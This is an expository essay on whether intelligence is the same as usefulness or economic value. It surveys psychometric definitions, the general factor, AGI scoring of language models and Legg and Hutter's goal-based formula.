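# Is intelligence the same as usefulness? Definitions of intelligence and the problem of equating it with economic value

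## What the question is, and what a definition of intelligence must do

Psychologists use the word "intelligence" for a general mental ability in people, and computer scientists have extended it to machines. It has no standard definition. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) list some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, and concede that it is hard to argue that any one of them is objectively the correct one. Usefulness is how far a system's actions serve someone's ends. People often conflate the two. The psychologist Howard Gardner, for instance, defined an intelligence as an ability to solve problems or create products "that are valued within one or more cultural settings". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that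 outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Four cases show how intelligence differs from usefulness. A pocket calculator is useful for filling in a tax form and multiplies faster than any human, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. A skilled swindler is intelligent, since he reads people well, plans months ahead and changes his story when it starts to fail, but he leaves nearly everyone he deals with worse off. He does serve his own ends, so a claim about usefulness must always specify who benefits. An intelligent mathematician may spend thirty years on theorems that nobody will ever pay for. A thermostat that brings her room to 20 degrees every day reaches its goal far more reliably than she reaches hers, but it would be odd to call it more intelligent than her.

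These cases rely on how people ordinarily talk, and someone proposing a definition could overrule them. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows an example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. The everyday word "fish" once included whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excluded them, and the change was worthwhile because the new concept still worked in most of the old cases and helped science more. Someone who thinks intelligence is simply usefulness can likewise say that ordinary speakers are wrong about the calculator. This is legitimate, but the more of the four cases a definition overturns, the more benefit its defender has to show.

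### Three claims that sound alike

"Intelligence is useful" can mean at least three things:

1. Intelligence causes usefulness. Systems serve people's ends better because they are intelligent.
2. Usefulness is a measure of intelligence. From how useful a system is, an observer can tell how intelligent it is.
3. Intelligence is usefulness. The two words name one thing.

The causal claim is the easiest to support. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, report that scores on standard intelligence tests predict later academic performance and success in other mentally demanding pursuits. This correlation is some evidence for the claim, but it could have other explanations. For example, a good school could raise both test scores and later success.

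The evidence for the causal claim does not establish the measurement claim, which is that a system's usefulness is evidence of its intelligence. This holds only if usefulness is more common among intelligent systems than unintelligent ones. Suppose that 90% of intelligent systems are useful to their owners. If 10% of unintelligent systems are also useful, learning that a system is useful multiplies the odds that it is intelligent by nine. If 90% of unintelligent systems are useful, as hammers and calculators are, the odds don't change. The causal claim could still be true in the second case, because intelligence could be what makes the intelligent systems useful even if other properties make hammers useful.

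Resources are another such reason. The essay *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* imagines that Bill Gates gives someone ten billion dollars. The recipient can now achieve far more, in far more settings, but it would be strange to say the gift made them more intelligent.

Even if usefulness were a perfect measure of intelligence, that would not prove the identity claim. Temperature determines the height of the mercury in a thermometer so regularly that people use the height to read the temperature. The height still isn't the temperature, because mercury freezes at about −39 °C and can't track the air as it gets colder. The identity claim requires that no possible system be intelligent without being useful, or useful without being intelligent, so a single agreed counterexample would refute it. The mathematician and the calculator therefore threaten the identity claim much more than the causal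 claim, which allows exceptions.

Equating intelligence with usefulness also means that intelligence can't explain usefulness. If the two are the same, "this system is useful because it is intelligent" explains as little as "he is unmarried because he is a bachelor". Anyone who wants intelligence to explain why some systems are worth more than others needs a definition that keeps the two separate.

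Part of this dispute is about words. *Playing Taboo* retells the old puzzle about whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody is there. One man uses "sound" to mean vibrations in the air and the other uses it to mean a listener's experience, so once they stop using the word, they have nothing left to dispute. The essay recommends doing the same with "intelligence" and naming the ability one has in mind. That is good advice, but it doesn't settle the causal claim or the measurement claim, because whether a named ability makes systems more useful, and whether their usefulness reveals that ability, are questions of fact whatever words we use.

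### Agents, goals and rewards

Many technical definitions start from an agent and an environment. The agent is whatever makes the choices, such as a person, a dog, or a program. The environment is everything the agent acts on and gets observations from. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses, before they settle, how many heads will show. A right guess wins both coins, and a wrong one wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is its action, the fallen coins are its observation, and the winnings are its reward. Reward is a number that the agent receives from the environment after each action and tries to make as large as possible over time. Whoever decides what earns reward therefore sets the agent's goal.

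With two fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so a player who always guesses "one" makes 50 cents a round on average, compared with 25 cents for always guessing "none" or "two". If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds, and a good player eventually notices and switches to guessing "two".

Performance is how well a system does on a given task on a given occasion, while ability is what it could do if it tried. A player who guesses "two" on fair coins and wins has performed well without showing any ability. Legg and Hutter give another example, in which a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or No?" The player keeps the note after a "Yes" and loses it after a "No". By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "Yes" every time, and has no way of knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who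 says "Yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say "No" and live. On their account, the intelligent choice is the one most likely to succeed given what the player knows, even if it turns out badly.

Effort can also make performance differ from ability. The psychologist Cyril Burt, quoted in Legg and Hutter's collection, wrote that testers try to rule out the effects of a child's zeal and industry. A bored child may score badly on a test she could have done well on.

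A goal can be all or nothing, such as winning a game, but most agents prefer some outcomes to others by degrees. A utility function represents these preferences by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Reward comes from the environment, whereas a utility function describes the agent's own preferences. The numbers also have no natural scale, so adding 3 to all of them or multiplying them all by 5 leaves the preferences they describe unchanged. If one agent reaches an outcome worth 40 on its scale and another reaches one worth 80 on its own, the numbers don't show which agent did better.

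Economic value is what buyers pay, or would pay, for what a system produces. It can be higher or lower than usefulness would suggest. A swindler's victims pay him a lot for something that harms them, and a theorem may help engineers who never pay for it.

AGI is an AI system with broad abilities at or above human level, but definitions differ beyond that. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, treats the level of an ability and its generality as separate dimensions. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, shows how much a claim about AGI can depend on the definition. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult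 on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against different families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed if AGI meant performance on tasks, but failed if it meant a human-like profile of mental abilities or efficiency in learning new skills. He could not settle it under an economic definition without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. One person did all the scoring and nobody has repeated it, so the individual verdicts deserve some caution, but a second scorer would probably still find that the definitions give different results.

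### What people want a definition for

One purpose of a definition of intelligence is to explain behaviour. A psychologist who wants to know why one child learns algebra faster than another needs a definition that identifies a cause of the learning. "She learns fast because she is a fast learner" restates the observation without explaining it.

Measuring progress requires a fixed scale. IQ scores are poorly suited to this because, as Legg and Hutter explain, testers adjust them so that the average is 100. A score therefore gives a person's standing relative to a group. For machines, that group would change with every new model, and some members might outscore others by many orders of magnitude.

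Other people want to forecast a system's effects, such as what it will do to the labour market or to a rival. A forecast of what someone will bring about should include the gift of ten billion dollars, even though an explanation of that person's cleverness has to leave it out. Small changes in wording also matter a great deal in forecasting. In survey results that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date at which experts expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, but the even-odds date for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing, was 2116.

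And some people have needed a definition to settle a contract. Under OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) observes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the wording of OpenAI's Charter was too loose for a contract, and traces what the companies did about it. According to a press report in December 2024, they had agreed that AGI would be achieved once OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. In October 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 the companies dropped the AGI clause, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite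 their deal*. Under the new terms that OpenAI (2026) published, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

The $100 billion figure makes some sense for its purpose, because two companies in a dispute need a threshold that outsiders can check, and accountants can estimate profits. But it is nearly useless for explaining what a system can do, since a narrow product with enough customers might reach that figure and a brilliant one that its owner gave away might not.

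It may be better to ask which definition of intelligence is most satisfactory than which is true. Carnap, as Chen reports, took this approach to inexact everyday concepts, and judged proposed definitions by their similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness for science and simplicity. He also found that people had used "probability" for two separate concepts, roughly the support that evidence gives a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" might also turn out to name separate concepts with no broader one covering them, but Chen hopes it doesn't. He wants the word to have the same sense whether we are comparing two programs or two people, since otherwise we couldn't compare people with machines at all.

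### Four tests for a definition

The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew up a list of eight criteria for a definition of intelligence while answering an economist, Robin Hanson, who had suggested measuring it as economists measure productivity. The list is in Yudkowsky (2008), *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, and it condenses into four tests:

1. Does the definition apply to non-humans?
2. Does it give degrees?
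3. Can it compare systems with different aims?
4. Can anyone measure it in practice?

Yudkowsky argues that a definition of intelligence should include non-humans, joking that the Wright brothers would not have got far with a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon. He also uses aeroplanes to argue that the definition should allow for degrees. Builders who know only whether a machine has left the ground cannot work out how close the next one is to flying, so they need a quantity such as lift.

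Systems with different aims are harder to compare, because utility functions have no common scale. This was also Yudkowsky's main objection to an economic measure of intelligence. He adds that an observer should be able to recognise intelligence from what a system does, without first assuming its goals. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes ranking outcomes by the system's own preferences and calculating how small a fraction of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one it reached.

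That proposal does badly on practical measurement because, as Yudkowsky admits, nobody can calculate the figure for a real-world problem. He thought the conflict was fundamental. A chess rating is easy to measure, comes in degrees, and applies to both programs and people. But it compares only players who are trying to win at chess and follow the rules. Outside the game, he notes, taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand counts as creative. Tests that are easy to run tend to restrict goals and actions in this way.

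How much weight each test deserves depends on the purpose. Lawyers drafting a contract need a practical measurement but don't need a comparison of different aims. Someone worried about machines very unlike people needs that comparison and has much less need for a practical measurement.

A definition can pass all four and still be inadequate. One of Chen's examples defines intelligence as the time it takes to run 100 metres. This definition applies to dogs and robots, allows for degrees, can be measured with a stopwatch, and doesn't depend on what the runner wants out of life. But it fails Carnap's requirement of similarity, because it has nothing to do with what anyone means by "intelligence".

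Four positions are the main candidates:

- Intelligence is the general mental ability, covering reasoning, planning and learning, that intelligence tests measure.
- Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, the formula that Legg and Hutter distilled from their collection.
- Intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills, relative to what a system already knows and how much experience it gets, as the AI researcher François Chollet holds (Chollet (2019), *On the Measure of Intelligence*).
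- Intelligence, or at any rate the general kind that AI companies are trying to build, is the ability to do work that people pay for, which is the idea in OpenAI's Charter.

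## Intelligence as the mental ability that tests measure

Psychologists began measuring intelligence before they agreed on what it was. In the 1880s the English scientist Francis Galton assumed that intelligent people have sharper senses, so he tried to measure intelligence by testing people's eyesight and hearing. Minton (1998) reports in *Introduction to New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level* that by 1901 the American psychologist James McKeen Cattell and his students had found no relationship between sensory test results and academic grades, and researchers largely gave up on the tests.

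In 1904 the French minister of public instruction appointed the psychologist Alfred Binet to a commission on Paris schoolchildren who couldn't keep up in class. The commission wanted special teaching for these children and needed a way to identify them. Binet and a physician, Théodore Simon, tried out short tasks on children whom adults already considered normal or slow, and kept thirty tasks that clearly separated the two groups. The easiest was to follow a lighted match with the eyes, and the hardest was to explain the difference between abstract words such as "boredom" and "weariness".

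In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) tried to measure children's natural intelligence rather than their schooling, so he gave them nothing to read or write. He thought the core of intelligence was judgment, which he also called practical sense and "the faculty of adapting one's self to circumstances". Sharp senses weren't necessary, since Helen Keller was blind and deaf but very intelligent. A good memory wasn't sufficient, since a girl he was observing had a far better memory than his own but very poor judgment. He thought judgment mattered because people who lack it struggle in practical life. Binet therefore believed a version of the causal claim, but his tasks didn't test whether a child was useful to anyone.

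The scale ranked children, but it didn't measure intelligence the way a ruler measures length, as Binet admitted. In 1908 he and Simon sorted the tasks by age, placing a task at the six-year level if 75% of six-year-olds passed it. A six-year-old who did as well as the average eight-year-old had a "mental level" of eight, but not necessarily a third more intelligence than her classmates. The American journalist Walter Lippmann made a similar complaint about the army's tests in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), warning that people mistake an intelligence test for a foot rule because its results are numbers. But he didn't object to Binet's original purpose, and in *The Abuse Of The Tests* (1922) he granted that tests might be a considerable help in sorting children into school classes.

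In 1923 the American psychologist Edwin Boring gave the most famous definition in this tradition, writing in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test". He meant this as a starting point, which psychologists could extend by looking at correlations. Taken literally, the definition would make sprinting part of intelligence if a tester added a race to the test. But adults' sprint times would probably have little to do with their other scores, whereas people who do well at arithmetic also tend to do well at vocabulary. Boring inferred that each mental test measures a special ability plus something common to all of them, and he reserved the word "intelligence" for the common part. He compared the common part to power, and the special abilities to machines that use it.

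Boring also mentions competent army surgeons who had scored low on the tests but whose value to the army nobody questioned. In his view, they had less power and so had taken longer to become good surgeons, but they still had the knowledge and skill. Usefulness depends on what people have learned as well as on their intelligence, so a very useful person may have only modest intelligence.

Later definitions were more specific about what intelligence does. David Wechsler, who designed widely used tests for adults, defined it as a person's global capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with their environment. This definition refers to goals and success, but Wechsler didn't specify who has to benefit, so a swindler could satisfy it.

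*Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1997) reprinted a statement that Gottfredson drafted for the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994 and that 52 researchers signed. The statement described intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly, and is "not merely book learning, a narrow academic skill, or test-taking smarts". It also defended *The Bell Curve*, which claimed that differences in average IQ between racial groups might be partly genetic. Mainstream scientists now reject that claim, but the definition doesn't depend on it.

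### The general factor

Suppose that a thousand adults take four tests: vocabulary, visual puzzles, arithmetic, and repeating strings of digits from memory. A correlation of 1 between two tests would mean that people's scores on one perfectly predict their scores on the other, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they don't help at all. These invented figures show the usual pattern:

| | Vocabulary | Puzzles | Arithmetic | Digits |
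|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Puzzles | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Digits | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

The correlations between scores on different mental tests are all positive. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that this happens because a single general factor, *g*, contributes to performance on every test. A test's loading is its correlation with this factor. If two tests have nothing in common except the factor, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings.

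That lets us calculate the loadings without observing the factor. If the loadings of vocabulary, puzzles, arithmetic and digits are *v*, *p*, *a* and *d*, the table gives *vp* = 0.72, *va* = 0.63 and *pa* = 0.56. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves *v*², so *v*² = 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, and *v* = 0.9. Then *p* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.7, and the correlation between vocabulary and digits gives *d* = 0.54 ÷ 0.9 = 0.6. We haven't used the last two correlations, so we can use them to check the theory. The theory predicts 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for puzzles and digits and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for arithmetic and digits, which match the table.

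Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in people's scores that the factor accounts for. That share is 81% for vocabulary but only 36% for digits, and it averages 57.5% across the four tests.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that scores on tests like these can be correlated even if no single ability makes people good or bad at all four. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated skills, and a test score is the sum of the skills the test uses. Vocabulary uses 81 of them, puzzles 64, arithmetic 49 and digits 36, all picked at random. Vocabulary and puzzles will then share about 52 skills, which is enough to produce a correlation of about 0.72. The other pairs also come out roughly as in the table. The same correlations therefore fit either a single mental power or 100 unrelated skills, some of which the tests share. If Thomson was right, *g* could still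 predict how useful someone will be, but it would summarise the causes of their usefulness rather than being one of them.

In real data, unlike in the table, some tests correlate more strongly than one factor can explain, usually because they resemble each other, so psychologists have added further factors below *g*. The standard scheme is Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after Raymond Cattell (no relation to James), John Horn and John Carroll. The general factor is at the top. Below it are broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), acquired knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed. At the bottom are more than 80 narrow abilities, such as scanning a maze for the way out. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from an account by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, including some that few people would call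 intelligence, such as smell and touch. Two people with the same overall score can differ widely in these abilities. For example, one might reason well but slowly, while the other works quickly but struggles with unfamiliar problems.

### Objections from Gardner and Sternberg

Howard Gardner rejects the idea of one general intelligence and argued that there are several separate ones, including musical, bodily and interpersonal intelligence. Most intelligence tests consist of verbal, numerical and spatial problems that people solve at a desk, so it isn't surprising that the scores correlate. As evidence for separate intelligences, Gardner pointed to brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare the others, and to people with a single extraordinary talent. Binet had met similar cases, such as children who did badly on his tests but knew many songs.

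These cases don't refute the general factor, which describes a tendency across many people. A correlation of 0.5 allows many exceptions. Ordinary tests also measure Gardner's linguistic, logical and spatial intelligences, and scores on those tests correlate. His case is better for music and dance, though whether to call them intelligences or talents is partly a question about words. His definition also makes intelligence depend on a kind of usefulness, because an intelligence has to produce something that a culture values. This has the odd result that a composer's ability would stop being an intelligence if everyone lost interest in music, even though she could still do everything she could before.

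The psychologist Robert Sternberg thinks conventional tests leave out too much of what people need in life. He defines "successful intelligence" as the ability to achieve one's goals, within one's culture, by using one's strengths and making up for one's weaknesses. It requires creative and practical abilities as well as the analytical ones that school tests measure. If he is right, someone who does poorly on school tests could still be very good at handling the problems they face where they live.

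In *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence*, Sternberg and his colleagues (2001) tested this idea in a village in western Kenya. They tested 85 children aged 12 to 15 on reasoning, vocabulary, schoolwork and knowledge of herbal medicines, which the villagers use to fight illness and regard as important. Knowledge of medicines had no clear relationship with reasoning, and the children who knew most about medicines tended to have smaller vocabularies. Overall, its correlations with the academic tests were negligible or negative, even after the researchers allowed for the families' social and economic position.

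A defender of *g* can explain the negative correlations by how the children spent their time. A child who spends her afternoons learning about plants from her grandmother has less time for English. Both tests measure knowledge, and a general ability to learn helps people acquire only the knowledge they have a chance to learn. The lack of correlation with reasoning is harder to explain, because someone who reasons well should learn about medicines faster. But with only 85 children, a true correlation of 0.2 could easily look like no correlation.

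The study is therefore weak evidence against a general factor, but much better evidence that test scores can be a poor guide to usefulness in a particular place. For example, the child with the largest vocabulary would have been a poor choice to help a villager with a sick baby. Sternberg goes further and concludes that knowing the medicines is itself a form of intelligence. His later idea of "adaptive intelligence" also includes the interests of other people.

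### Giving the tests to machines

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) applies Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to AI. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It leaves out McGrew's six physical or sensory abilities and uses the rest to define ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI Score". McGrew co-wrote the paper, which may help explain why it calls the theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition.

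Their definition specifies tasks and doesn't supply a fixed set of questions, so anyone can try the tasks on a system and grade it. One of the reasoning tasks is to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards when the only feedback is "right" or "wrong". A memory task is to summarise the ending of a novel that the user showed the system the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

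| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged". GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories. Users often work around this gap by putting everything relevant into the text that the system reads before it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues think that these workarounds conceal a missing ability. Similarly, a forgetful lawyer who takes excellent notes may hide her poor memory from clients, but a memory test would reveal it.

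The total depends heavily on how the domains are combined, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings could be reasonable. If memory storage counted double, GPT-5 would score 52%, and if it didn't count at all, 63%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights because a system could earn nine points for speed and still be unable to retain anything from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes a related objection, that adding up the domains lets a high score in one hide a zero in another. Multiplying the ten scores would avoid this, but GPT-5 would then get zero, which seems too harsh for a system that can do calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile, and give the example of a system that scores 90% but still has a form of amnesia.

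Aguilera Briones adds that psychologists developed Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory independently of AI, but the weights and the adaptation of the tests are later choices that need to be disclosed. He also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether it is enough for a system to do the tasks when prompted.

The score proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues also doesn't match Binet's idea of intelligence. Seeing and hearing make up 20% of the total, so Helen Keller couldn't have scored more than 80%. Hendrycks and colleagues were describing a complete human-like mind, and their score may be a good measure of how close a machine comes to one. But Binet used Keller to argue that people can be very intelligent without sight or hearing, and it isn't clear why a machine should need them to be intelligent.

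The published scores are also getting old. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Scores for newer models might not reflect all of their progress, because the scale stops at the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI reports that its newer model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. That couldn't raise the mathematics score, since GPT-5 already had the full ten points. In an introduction to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95% on this scale by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

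### Do AI models have a general factor?

AI developers test their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Researchers can therefore look for a common factor in models' results, as they do with people's scores on mental tests. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 language models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they found a factor that contributed to every benchmark, with an average loading of 0.81, and that accounted for 65.6% of the variation in results. They also needed a second factor, for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

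Later studies found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. Even this small sample had an exception to the pattern, a correlation of just 0.04 between a programming benchmark and a difficult test of general knowledge.

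As with people, the general factor doesn't fully explain how scores on different tests correlate. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports that two benchmarks containing mathematics correlated more strongly than the general factor predicted. Two others, one testing common sense and the other testing whether models avoid popular falsehoods, correlated negatively once the factor was taken into account. This may be because a model that is good at giving the expected answer does worse when that answer is wrong. An earlier study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues found three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) instead of one. The number of factors seems to depend on the choice of models, benchmarks and statistical method.

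A common factor is also weaker evidence of a general mental ability than it seems. If a researcher tested schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, shoe size would correlate strongly with vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed, because all of them increase with age. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing children of the same age. Scale can produce the same effect in language models. Developers have made newer models larger and trained them on more data, and these models tend to do better at nearly everything. In Burnell's study, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. Hendrycks and colleagues cite further research, including Ilić and Gignac's, that links many capabilities to the amount of computation used in training. A better study would compare models trained with the same amount of computation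 and see how much of the common factor remained.

Models also resemble one another more than people do. Many of those on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals, so 591 models provide much less evidence than 591 unrelated people would. Developers use similar methods and overlapping text from the internet, and some train on material very close to the benchmarks. If a company prepares its model for ten popular benchmarks, all ten scores will go up together, even if the model gets no better at unfamiliar problems.

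This doesn't make the factor an illusion, although *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) claims it is one. The paper presents as a theorem that a general factor in language models depends on their training data, architecture, prompts and the way they split up text, and has nothing in common with human *g*. But the theorem only lists possible influences and derives nothing from them. The paper also reports that eight models all got perfect scores on a 50-item test, and treats this as a failure of measurement. It calculates that the odds of this happening by chance are about 1 in 10^120, but that only rules out guessing, and the simpler explanation is that the test was too easy for the models.

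Ilić and Gignac asked in the title of their paper whether the factor indicates general intelligence or general achievement. Psychologists have long drawn this distinction. The 1919 article *Intelligence and Efficiency Tests Distinguished* explains that two pupils of very different innate ability can get the same score in addition because one has had more or better training. Binet tried to avoid this problem by giving children nothing to read in his tests. Nobody can test a language model this way, because it can't do anything useful until developers have trained it on enormous amounts of text.

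A benchmark score can still be good evidence of ability, meaning what a system could do if it tried, since that includes everything it has learned. It is much weaker evidence of the capacity Binet was looking for, which children have apart from their lessons. The common factor in benchmark scores probably reflects both this capacity and learning, and correlations between the scores can't separate the two without information about how the models were trained.

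### Usefulness as a check on the tests

From the beginning, psychologists have checked their tests against practical success. They abandoned Cattell's sensory tests because the results were unrelated to grades, while Binet kept tasks that identified the children who struggled in class. Later researchers also checked whether test scores predicted performance at work. This history can make intelligence tests look like measures of usefulness.

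But the same reasoning would imply that an eye test measures driving ability. Opticians have reason to trust a letter chart if people who can read its bottom row can also read road signs from further away than others can, and reason to doubt it if they can't. The chart still measures only eyesight, and someone with perfect eyesight may drive badly because he is drunk. Similarly, psychologists should doubt that a test measures intelligence if people with high and low scores do equally well at school and at everything else, but not because one high scorer achieves little.

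On the psychologists' view, usefulness is evidence that a test works, but it isn't what the test measures. This view is compatible with the causal claim but not with the identity claim. It allows usefulness to be some evidence of intelligence, though not strong evidence in any one case, as Boring's surgeons show. Hendrycks and colleagues also refuse to equate AGI with economic value, because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. They add that their score doesn't directly predict automation. Someone who wants to know how much work GPT-5 can take over would therefore have to try it on that work rather than rely on its score of 57%.

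## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

Many AI researchers define intelligence by what it achieves and leave open which mental abilities produce it. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".

The word "computational" is important because strength and money also help people achieve goals. By McCarthy's definition, the recipient of the ten billion dollars is no more intelligent than before. McCarthy also expected a computer's score on an IQ test to be only weakly related to its usefulness, because a child who can repeat a long string of digits tends to do well at other mental tasks, but even a very limited computer can repeat one.

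McCarthy's definition has two gaps. When asked whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that didn't depend on comparisons with humans, he answered "Not yet", because researchers couldn't say in general which kinds of computation they wanted to call intelligent. He also didn't define a goal. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, summarises a 2016 essay in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton asks whether a thermostat is trying to achieve one. Sutton, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, answers that a system has a goal if an observer finds it useful to understand its behaviour in terms of a goal. But then two observers could disagree about whether a system has goals, and so about whether it is intelligent.

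### From 70 definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter tried to fill both gaps. They collected some 70 definitions of intelligence, listed ten that seemed to take a similar view, including Binet's, Wechsler's and Sternberg's, and looked for common features. These definitions treat intelligence as a property of an individual dealing with something outside themselves. They tend to mention success or adaptation, which implies that the individual has a goal. They also emphasise learning and new situations, which implies that the individual doesn't know in advance what they will face. Legg and Hutter combined these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

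This sentence doesn't mention reasoning, planning or abstract thought, which are central to the definition that Gottfredson drafted. These abilities still matter under Legg and Hutter's definition, since an agent without them would fail in many environments. But they regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and a machine might get the same effect from abilities that humans don't have.

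The phrase "wide range" excludes narrow successes. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the only goal, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. There is also a mathematical reason to require more than one environment. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) proves that no single environment can test intelligence if agents and environments involve no chance. For any agent, a second agent that ignores everything it observes and repeats a fixed list of the first agent's actions in that environment will earn exactly the same reward.

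### Building the formula

Legg and Hutter then expressed the sentence mathematically. The agent, written π, is a rule for choosing the next action given everything so far. The environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward given everything so far. Nothing else about the agent matters, so it could be a person pressing buttons or a program that types the digits of some number regardless of what it observes.

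The agent also has to find out what its goal is. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would exclude dogs and most machines. Legg and Hutter therefore convey the goal through rewards, much as an animal trainer uses treats. A dog may only want more treats, but the trainer can get it to sit or solve a puzzle by giving it treats for doing so.

*V*(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on when the count stops. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, so that it has about 90 after 100 rounds. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. It has only 36 after 100 rounds, but after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900. Which agent did better depends on how much early rewards count compared with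 late ones. In Legg and Hutter's definition, this is set by how each environment spreads its rewards over time, so fast learners have an advantage where most of the reward comes in the first few rounds, and patient agents where it comes later. They admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, which keeps *V* between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter's wide range of environments consists of every environment that meets this condition and whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits what we have observed. An intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8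 for the first four numbers, and its fifth is 58. People answer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has the same problem, because many hypotheses fit what it has seen. Legg and Hutter want agents that favor simple hypotheses to do better on average, so they give simple environments more weight.

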